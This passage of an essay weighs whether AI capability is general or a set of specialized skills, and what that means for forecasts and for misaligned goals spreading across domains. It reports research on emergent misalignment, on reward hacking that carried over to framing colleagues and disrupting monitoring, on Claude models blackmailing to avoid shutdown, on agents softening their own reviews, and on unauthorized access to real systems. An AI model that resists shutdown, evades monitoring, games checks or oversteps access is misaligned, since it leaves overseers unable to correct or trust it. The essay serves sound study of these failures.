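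Thane Ruthenis, who argued that novelty favours search, thinks generality has a threshold, as it does in computers. A machine either can carry out any computation, given enough memory, or it can't, and one that falls just short is far less capable. Ruthenis thinks a general mind needs a way to represent any new kind of situation and a planner that can use those representations. An animal learns what a fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time, by tasting it, whereas a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out some strategy before making a move. In Ruthenis's view, no collection of learned responses amounts to this ability, and a system that acquires it could eventually master any field.

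But the threshold for computers is very low. Ordinary computers passed it decades ago, yet they can do almost nothing without a suitable program. The important differences among machines above the threshold are in speed, memory and stored knowledge, all of them matters of degree.

Gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in benchmark scores, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure at a long task into frequent success. The rise in AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to nearly 100% within months therefore need not mean that a system crossed a threshold.

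The model with the highest score also did much worse at Epoch AI's office work, which we wouldn't expect from a planner that works everywhere. Ruthenis answers that a new general ability might start out weak, so habit would still determine most behavior. That is possible, but as Ruthenis acknowledges, it makes the threshold very hard to detect by testing a system from the outside.

Quintin Pope takes a middle position in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky had said that if people were fully general, they would be as good at programming as they are at running or throwing. Pope thinks powerful cognition comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. People evolved a learning process biased towards skills that helped our ancestors survive, but they still have to learn most of those skills. Similarly, researchers designed the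 transformer for language, but with almost no changes it can learn to recognize images, process sound and play games. People can't do much to change how they learn, but they can change their own training data by reading a book or running an experiment.

Pope's view fits the evidence on transfer fairly well. Reward training on one subject helped with other subjects mainly where pretraining had covered them, and Moonshot's model kept most of its improvement at hacking after the company removed cyberattack material from its training data. A system's competence seems to depend on its data, but data from related fields can help a lot. Pope also points out that the AI systems that write the best poems are general language models, a counterexample to the claim that specialists outperform generalists.

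### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They also proved that we can recover this model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses.

Suppose a lever works 30% of the time, and we want to learn this rate from an agent that has practised with it. We tell the agent to press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. It succeeds if it presses A and the lever works at most twice, or if it presses B and the lever works more than twice. A gives a 38% chance of success and B gives 62%, so a competent agent presses B. If we change "twice" to "three times", A's chance rises to 65%, and the agent switches to A. The switch shows that the lever works about three times in ten, and goals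 with more pulls could give a finer estimate.

In the general version, p is the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. Each goal is a sequence of at most n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Our estimate p̂ then satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

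If p is one half and the agent always does at least 80% as well as possible, the error is at most 11 percentage points for goals with 51 subgoals and 3.5 points for goals with 501.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random. For an agent that acts partly at random, the bound on the error is looser, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal must be more than half the best possible chance. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals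 than the original theorem required.

Richens and colleagues found an exception for agents concerned only with the next step, which can behave optimally without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

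None of this shows that a general agent searches. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, whether or not the agent uses that model to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an entry involves no search.

The theorem also concerns many goals within one environment, so it doesn't imply that an agent will do well in a different one. If anything, it's a reason to forecast each domain separately. Richens and colleagues conclude that we can count on an agent to achieve long-term goals only in domains where it can learn how things work. Elsewhere it will have to learn as it goes, and it can't do that faster than the environment responds.

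### One index or many forecasts

Forecasters who accept the compact hypothesis can extrapolate a single index of AI capability and expect most fields to follow it. Under the ensemble hypothesis, they have to examine each field separately for how much data it has, how quickly and reliably feedback arrives, and what resources practice requires. Pope's view suggests combining the two approaches, with an index for the progress all fields share and an adjustment for each field.

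Automatic tests can check a fix for a software bug in seconds, and we can suppose that each attempt costs one cent. By contrast, a new shop costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its owner may need a year to find out whether the site was a good choice.

Suppose AI systems now succeed 20% of the time at each of two jobs: fixing bugs, and a task for a retailer that has records of 1,000 shops and opens 100 more each year. At fixing bugs, their odds of success have been rising eightfold each year while the total amount of practice has grown tenfold. One forecaster attributes the whole eightfold rise to general progress. Another thinks general progress doubled the odds and practice multiplied them by four. A third attributes the whole rise to practice. All three assume that multiplying the amount of practice by a given factor helps equally in both jobs.

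| Explanation for progress at fixing bugs | Bugs after 1 year | Shop sites after 1 year | Bugs after 3 years | Shop sites after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General progress | 67% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| General progress and practice | 67% | 35% | 99% | 70% |
| Practice | 67% | 21% | 99% | 24% |

The forecasters agree completely about bugs, so more data on bugs can't show which of them is right. An index made up mostly of tasks with quick, automatic checks can't show this either. To decide between the explanations, we need to see how fast AI systems improve at choosing sites.

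The cost of practice makes the gap hard to close. If developers have made a million attempts to fix bugs, reaching a billion would cost about $10 million. To match that thousandfold increase, the retailer would need a million shops. It could instead use other retailers' records or test sites in a simulation of its customers, but a simulation is useful only if it captures what makes real customers visit a shop.

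METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in most fields but from very different levels, so a reasonable forecast might use one growth rate for most fields and add a delay for those that started behind. This won't work everywhere, since self-driving improved much more slowly.

### How forecasters handle this in practice

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried several of these methods. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) called METR's time horizon for coding the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in that approach. It is unclear how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should accelerate. The group now prefers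 to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, and it has also tried using revenue.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared several ways to predict when AI will be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also estimated a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

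The measurements behind these forecasts come mostly from coding and AI research. To extrapolate from them to all white-collar work, we have to assume either that the abilities will transfer to other fields or that automated researchers will soon build whatever those fields need. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, those researchers will still need data and feedback from each field, and some of that will be slow to collect.

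The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The date of AGI therefore depends on the occupation where AI progresses slowest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the institute's panel made in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. A forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

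The panel gave much earlier dates for software. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The AGI definition is much more demanding, so we can't attribute the whole gap to a belief that intelligence is specialized. But that belief is still important because the definition requires AI to meet the standard in every field. Suppose there are 20 fields, and AI has a 90% chance of meeting the standard in each by some date. The chance of meeting it in all 20 is also 90% if the fields depend on one ability, so that AI meets the standard in all of them or none, but only 12% if the fields are independent.

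Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The median expert surveyed expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

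That is a good reason to expect the software milestones sooner than the panel did. It is weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for AGI, because the AGI date depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly.

### Transformative or dangerous without being general

AI could transform an economy without matching people in every occupation. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that people are extremely useful despite being specialized, so specialized AI can be too. If a firm's staff spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI learns to do cheaply, they could produce up to 2.5 times as much by spending all their time on the other tasks. The gain would be smaller if the firm ran short of customers or materials. Even free and perfect AI couldn't raise output beyond 2.5 times its original level without taking over more tasks.

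*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses a toy model to show how an AI with uneven abilities could be the most powerful one to build. In the model, a system's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

If all three systems take the same effort to build, the specialist is the best choice, even though multiplying the scores penalizes weaknesses. The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that specialists don't combine well. In the essay's example, joining a social specialist to a spatial one gives scores of 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. If the combined system could keep the best of both, it would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000.

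Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, objected that evolution seems to have favoured generalists. People can specialize in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. This is decent evidence that a general learner can be the easiest way to get many skills. It doesn't show that a dangerous specialist would be hard to build, because no selection pressure favoured animals that could design viruses.

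Pope thinks the first transformative or dangerous AI systems will most likely still be worse than people at some tasks. A general system would have more ways to cause harm, since it could look for another route when one failed. But a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* notes that a person can supply the general intelligence that a narrow system lacks. For example, someone who wants to start a pandemic could use an AI that can only design viruses, even though the AI has no plans of its own.

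## Do misaligned goals carry over from one domain to another?

Many warnings about AI concern a system with a misaligned goal of its own, rather than one that a person misuses. The system might pick up this goal in one domain and later work in many others. To do deliberate harm in a new domain, it needs both the goal and the competence to pursue it there.

### Goals and the competence to pursue them

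Imagine an AI sales agent that earned rewards for each sale during training and learned to deceive customers. Its owner now puts it in charge of buying supplies.

| Does the deceit carry over? | Does the skill at negotiating carry over? | What the agent does as a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deceives suppliers convincingly |
| Yes | No | Tells suppliers lies that they see through |
| No | Yes | Negotiates honestly and well |
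| No | No | Negotiates honestly and badly |

Only the agent that keeps both does much deliberate harm. Clumsy lies would embarrass the owner, but they would also reveal the problem.

The expected harm depends on whether an agent's deceit and skill carry over to the same domains. If each carries over to five out of ten new domains, the agent could do deliberate harm in anywhere from zero to five of them. An agent with a general-purpose search would use the same planner to pursue its goal in every domain, so deceit and skill should carry over to mostly the same ones. In an agent made up of learned responses, one could easily carry over without the other.

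We also need to distinguish a lasting goal from a pattern of behaviour. An agent with a goal looks for another method when the first stops working. If suppliers started demanding written proof of every claim, an agent determined to get low prices might forge documents, while one with a habit of exaggerating would probably go on exaggerating. Most experiments look at single responses, and we can't tell from those which kind of agent we have.

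In an early experiment, Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that agents' skills could carry over to new situations without the intended goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same rewards, so training gave the agents no reason to prefer the intended goal. Because the agents behaved this way consistently across many new levels, their behaviour looks more like pursuit of a goal than a single odd response would, but a simple habit of moving right could explain much of it.

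### Soares's argument that capabilities outrun alignment

The CoinRun agents could do little damage, but Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expects the same kind of failure in systems that could do a great deal. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues from four main premises that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

1. Some AI system will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its most skilled feats. This assumes a general search ability, or something that does the same job.
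2. It will get there because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into. This assumes the compact hypothesis, or at least that the lessons shared between fields matter more than the ones specific to each.
3. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. A system can think equally well whatever it is trying to achieve. This premise doesn't require general search, and the CoinRun agents are a small example of it.
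4. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, so better reasoning will tend to break the restraints that training put in place. This assumes search again, because the system has to work out that a restraint is in its way and find a way around it.

Soares calls the resulting change a "sharp left turn" and supports his argument with an analogy to human evolution. The argument requires an AI that is general in the way people are and chimpanzees aren't, but the AI doesn't have to improve its own design.

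If the strong claim is true, and no search ability transfers far beyond the domains an agent was trained on, the argument becomes much weaker. A system would need experience of bioengineering before it became dangerous in that domain, and developers could watch how it behaved while it gained that experience. Its goals might still go wrong in unfamiliar domains, but it would usually be incompetent there too.

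Soares imagines a developer who trains a system to accept shutdown in video games and to give good answers to moral questions. The training works in both cases, and the developer concludes that alignment is easy. Soares thinks these successes are almost no evidence for that, because the system has not yet become capable enough for its restraints to fail. Soares admits this is inconvenient, since sceptics may see no evidence against their view until it is too late. Soares might reconsider if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but the essay doesn't specify which ones. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, and we can't say whether that counts as passing one.

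One reader asked why a system should learn to pursue goals coherently at about the same time as it becomes superhuman at science. The two abilities might rest on the same principles and still emerge at very different times. The reader pointed out that matter and energy are equivalent, but learning to produce huge amounts of energy did not let us produce huge amounts of matter. This is a good objection to the last premise. A system could be an excellent scientist for years without showing any consistent tendency to protect itself.

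### Is it easier to judge outcomes than to bring them about?

Beren Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortized optimization, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge argues that recognizing a good outcome is easier than achieving one. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the part of a system that predicts rewards is often a small addition to a much larger network, and it works well without much effort.

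Language models also learn about human values from pretraining, because people often write about them. If a system is unsure whether we would approve of something, it can assume that we wouldn't. It will miss some opportunities this way, but the assumption is fairly safe. Being unsure how to build a bridge is harder to deal with, because a cautious assumption doesn't tell the system how to build one.

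These are good reasons to expect that a capable system will understand what we want. But Soares already accepts this, and doubts only that the system will act on that understanding. Millidge partly concedes the point, admitting to not fully understanding how training instils values in a system that combines planning with learned habits.

Judging isn't always easy, either. In Epoch AI's tests, models rated their own output above better work by people. Millidge also warns that a system searching hard for plans that a learned judge rates highly may find the judge's mistakes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but wrongly gets the judge's top score. A system that considers ten random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to. The opponent that beat KataGo similarly won by finding positions that KataGo's network misjudged. A stronger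 search therefore needs a more reliable judge, and alignment that holds up in an agent relying on habit might fail in one that plans.

### How much the AI learns on its own

Steven Byrnes thinks each side is right about a different kind of system. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he describes open-ended learning as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them to generate more. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper can do this for a month and come out knowing more mathematics.

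Millidge's argument works well as long as people take part in each step of the loop. We can have opinions about things we don't know how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one, and an AI could learn that preference long before it learned any virology. If the AI discovers something that raises a new moral question, people can tell it what they think before it goes further.

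If the AI runs the loop alone, its own discoveries keep changing its situation. It will have options that nobody considered during training, and it may come to think about its old options in new ways. Its beliefs can stay accurate through these changes because observations correct them, as when a bad theory of physics makes bad predictions, but nothing corrects a bad goal in the same way.

An optimist could reply that a helpful AI would use the loop only for its assigned task. It might find a completely new way to think about protein folding without ever reconsidering why it helps people. Soares doubts this, arguing that such discoveries require a system to think about its own thinking, which would lead it to question its goals as well. Byrnes isn't sure that follows and considers this step neither safe by default nor doomed, but is pessimistic overall about systems that learn on their own.

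When Byrnes wrote the essay, no public model could run the whole loop to any significant degree. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem came closer, but OpenAI's staff guided their work, and mathematics has an external check that moral questions lack. The agents also had little occasion to reconsider their goals while working on one proof. Their success is therefore stronger evidence about the competence Soares predicted than about whether good goals would persist alongside it.

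### When narrow training has broad effects

Researchers can test a smaller version of the question by training a language model to behave badly in one domain and then checking others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* how Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code and found that it behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect that became known as emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found a similar spread after training models to stop refusing requests in particular areas, including cybersecurity.

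Either search or the prior could explain these results. If a model were a collection of separate habits, a bad habit in programming should stay there, so its spread seems to favour the search view. But a base model has learned from text in which a person who does one kind of harm often does others, so the prior may lead it to treat insecure code as a sign of a generally malicious writer.

A Bayesian mixture of three possible writers illustrates this. Before the new training, the model gives 99% weight to a careful writer, 0.9% to one who is malicious in everything, and 0.1% to one who is reckless only with code. The careful writer produces insecure code one time in ten, and the other two always do. After five insecure examples, the careful writer's weight is close to zero and the malicious writer's is about 90%. More insecure code can't change the nine-to-one ratio between the malicious and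 reckless writers, because both predict it equally well. Examples of sound medical advice would change it. If the malicious writer gives such advice half the time and the other two always do, four examples would cut the malicious writer's weight to about 36%.

Training a neural network isn't literally Bayesian updating, but other results fit this picture. Li and colleagues report an argument by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a test of 29 learning-rate schedules intended to prevent the spread. None improved behaviour in other domains without worsening the fit to the narrow data. The experiment used only one model and one training domain, so it doesn't rule out other remedies.

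### How far the bad behaviour reaches

Li and colleagues tested whether the harmful effect of narrow training fades as questions get further from the training data. If the training had given a model a general goal of doing harm, we might expect harmful answers wherever there was an opportunity. The researchers trained six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They asked each trained model 822 questions from real chatbot conversations. Each question gave a malicious assistant an opportunity to answer harmfully. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

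Before the harmful training, the researchers measured how far the original model's internal activations on each question were from its average activations on the training prompts. After the training, questions closer to the training prompts got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The original models' answers showed almost no correlation, at −0.07.

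This is good evidence that the spread depends on the data, though the correlation makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best results. The scoring model's marks also correlated only 0.60 with human marks. For the datasets of medical, financial and sports advice, open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer. Open-endedness didn't explain the result for insecure code.

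The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote some of the data without changing its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a computer function that returns the advice. Such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The format of the original lesson would matter little to a person who had decided to harm others.

A single internal setting for "evil" can't explain what Li and colleagues found, although earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets produce nearly the same change inside a model. Researchers can measure such a change as a direction, by comparing a model's average internal values in misaligned and normal answers. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a score of 0.77 where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated,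 with a score of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction for insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues go further and reject the idea that these models have taken on an evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with models that had only been told to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 in the trained models and −0.08 in the instructed ones. But the four instructed models varied widely, with correlations of −0.08, −0.28, −0.66 and +0.69, and the one at −0.66 showed as strong a pattern as its trained counterpart. The comparison therefore doesn't exclude a persona that appears more readily in some contexts than in others. My toy mixture of writers would behave this way if the model judged separately for each question which writer was likely to be answering.

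A lasting goal should also survive small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average harmfulness of a model's answers varied between versions, with a spread of 51 to 74 points out of 100 depending on the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar fragility. With response lengths equalized, its models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A few good examples had at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length.

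All of these experiments measure patterns of behaviour. They show that a model gives harmful answers in new domains, but they don't test whether it would work towards a harmful outcome over time or find another way to reach it when blocked. They also provide little evidence about the model's competence, since a coherent and malicious answer may not be a useful plan.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

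Reinforcement learning can also cause bad behaviour to spread, even when no one has chosen harmful examples. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated, such as making a program's tests report success without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

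Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They first trained four models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing three ways to cheat. They then rewarded the models for passing programming tests, which the models could pass using any of the three cheats. As a control, they ran the same reward training with the cheats disabled.

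Only the two Olmo models learned from the documents to cheat. The researchers trained each twice with different random seeds, then gave them six tests of misalignment.

| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
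| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the total, and the other five tests average 2.4%. Cheating clearly didn't make this model misbehave everywhere. The larger model did significantly worse than its control, but the comparison is less clear for the smaller one because its control also drifted towards misalignment.

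The documents themselves may have caused some of the harm. Two of the four models became more misaligned from reading about the cheats, before any reward training, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. In another version that combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat but became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking spreads inconsistently. That fits a set of loosely connected behaviours better than one new goal.

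Something similar may be happening in ordinary use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that ask other agents to review their work, and sometimes give instructions that make the review less critical. The essay tentatively attributes this to a general habit of downplaying problems, learned in training. An agent trying to hide its failures would behave the same way, so to distinguish the two explanations we would need to see what the agent does when it can't get a lenient review.

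### Good training spreads unevenly

If the prior helps bad behaviour spread, it might help good behaviour spread too. Anthropic tested this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

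| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

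Training on the conversations worked as well as training on the dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in them only gave advice and never had to act. The resulting model also did better in a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

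Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from gaps in safety training. That training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when Claude had to act as an agent, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, probably including a lot of science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. To change the prior, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

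These scenarios come closer to testing goals than single questions do. In one, Claude was instructed to serve American interests. It reasoned that shutdown would prevent this and that an engineer's affair gave it leverage. This is a small-scale example of Soares's last premise, but the goal came from the instructions, and there is no sign that it outlasted the scenario.

Other attempts to change the prior have had mixed results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents weakened on tests less similar to the training data. In more realistic tests of conversations and agents, it made little difference whether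 the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

Training a model to behave well and training it to behave badly may have more similar effects than they seem to, since both effects can weaken as situations become less like those in training. We also judge them by different standards. When a model gives harmful answers to 5% of questions unrelated to its training, we say that misalignment has spread if it was trained to behave badly, but that safety training has failed to generalize if it was trained to behave well.

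The advice conversations helped in a very different setting, which seems to contradict the pattern. But a conversation about someone else's ethical dilemma and a test in which the AI faces its own may be close together inside the model, even if they look far apart to us. Researchers could check this with the distance measure Li and Dai's team used on harmful training.

Developers can fix known problems in ways that carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a failure that researchers already knew how to measure.

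More broadly, however, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice conversations is consistent with this, because they stood out among many kinds of training that Anthropic tried.

In 2026, competent but unevenly aligned models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, all involving Claude models during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blames its own security practices, along with the models' biased reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of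 a narrow task.

The test gave these models a goal, so they didn't need a lasting one of their own. Their hacking skills worked as well on real systems as on simulated ones, and their restraint failed. In a later investigation, Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

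## Would dependence on priors prevent fast capability gains?

The harm from such failures depends partly on how fast capabilities rise, because developers need time to notice a problem in one generation of models before they build the next. Dependence on priors seems to guarantee that time, because if an agent has to learn each field from that field's own data, no single improvement can raise its abilities in every field at once. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* goes further, suggesting that if the ensemble hypothesis is true, strongly superhuman AI might not appear for a very long time, because additional improvements would earn too little to justify their cost.

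That forecast relies on a calculation about someone who bets on their predictions, where the returns from improving those predictions diminish quickly. The essay acknowledges that returns could rise sharply in markets where the winner takes most of the business, and competition between AI companies may well fit that description.

### Algorithms or content?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how fast AI would progress on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected large gains from better cognitive algorithms. He thought that once an AI could improve the way it thinks, each improvement would help it find the next, and it might go from modest to far superhuman abilities in weeks or hours. He also thought a single project could do this with little help from the rest of the economy.

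Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and special-purpose tools, and that any single insight about algorithms would add little by comparison. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since 1984. No project could accumulate that much content alone, so he expected firms to go on buying and copying one another's tools, with none getting far ahead.

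This view is compatible with fast growth overall. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson noted that farming and industry had each sped up economic growth enormously, and calculated that another change on that scale could shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. But Hanson objected to the idea that one system would leave all the others behind.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky stressed that a fairly simple program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that simple tools had long beaten people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that a limited number of such tools had never come close to adding up to a human mind.

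Language models have since given each of them some support. The models contain enormous amounts of content, and rival companies have stayed close together by using similar methods, much as Hanson expected. But one general learning method absorbed that content from text within months, whereas Cyc's staff spent decades entering theirs by hand. A capability can therefore consist mostly of content and still arrive quickly, which seriously weakens the inference from dependence on priors to slow progress.

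### What human evolution does and doesn't show

Yudkowsky's main precedent for fast capability gains is human evolution, which Soares also uses to argue for a sharp left turn. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have walked on the Moon. If a modest change to the brain could make that possible, a modest change to an AI's algorithms might produce a similar gain in capability.

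Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains humans' rapid rise differently. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this account, human brains had been improving gradually, and progress sped up sharply when people began to pass on what they had learned.

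The estimate is crude because it treats a genetic update and an update in a brain as equally informative. But even if it is a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, whereas evolution in effect ran billions of steps of learning in each brain and then deleted the result. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old computation would gain them little, because each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one.

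However, AI agents do lose much of what they learn while working. A language model that discovers a useful trick during a task normally loses it when the task ends, unless someone saves the trick and gives it to other agents or adds it to the training data. OpenAI did a little of this during the Navier–Stokes project by passing summaries of useful insights between groups of agents. A reliable way to collect everything that millions of agents learn could produce a noticeable jump, though probably a much smaller one than ours, because training already gets a large share of the computing power and developers train models on some of what earlier models produced.

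Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress and describes two ways it could happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time their contributions exceed people's. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for instance by running a fast cycle of biological experiments. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance, because today's systems already do both on a small scale.

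Pope also expects the gains to be less general. People became competent in so many fields because, over many generations, science widened the range of things they could learn from. If so, an AI's abilities shouldn't suddenly spread to new fields unless its training data does too. Dependence on data would then limit how widely abilities can suddenly spread more than how fast they can improve in fields with plentiful data.

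### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

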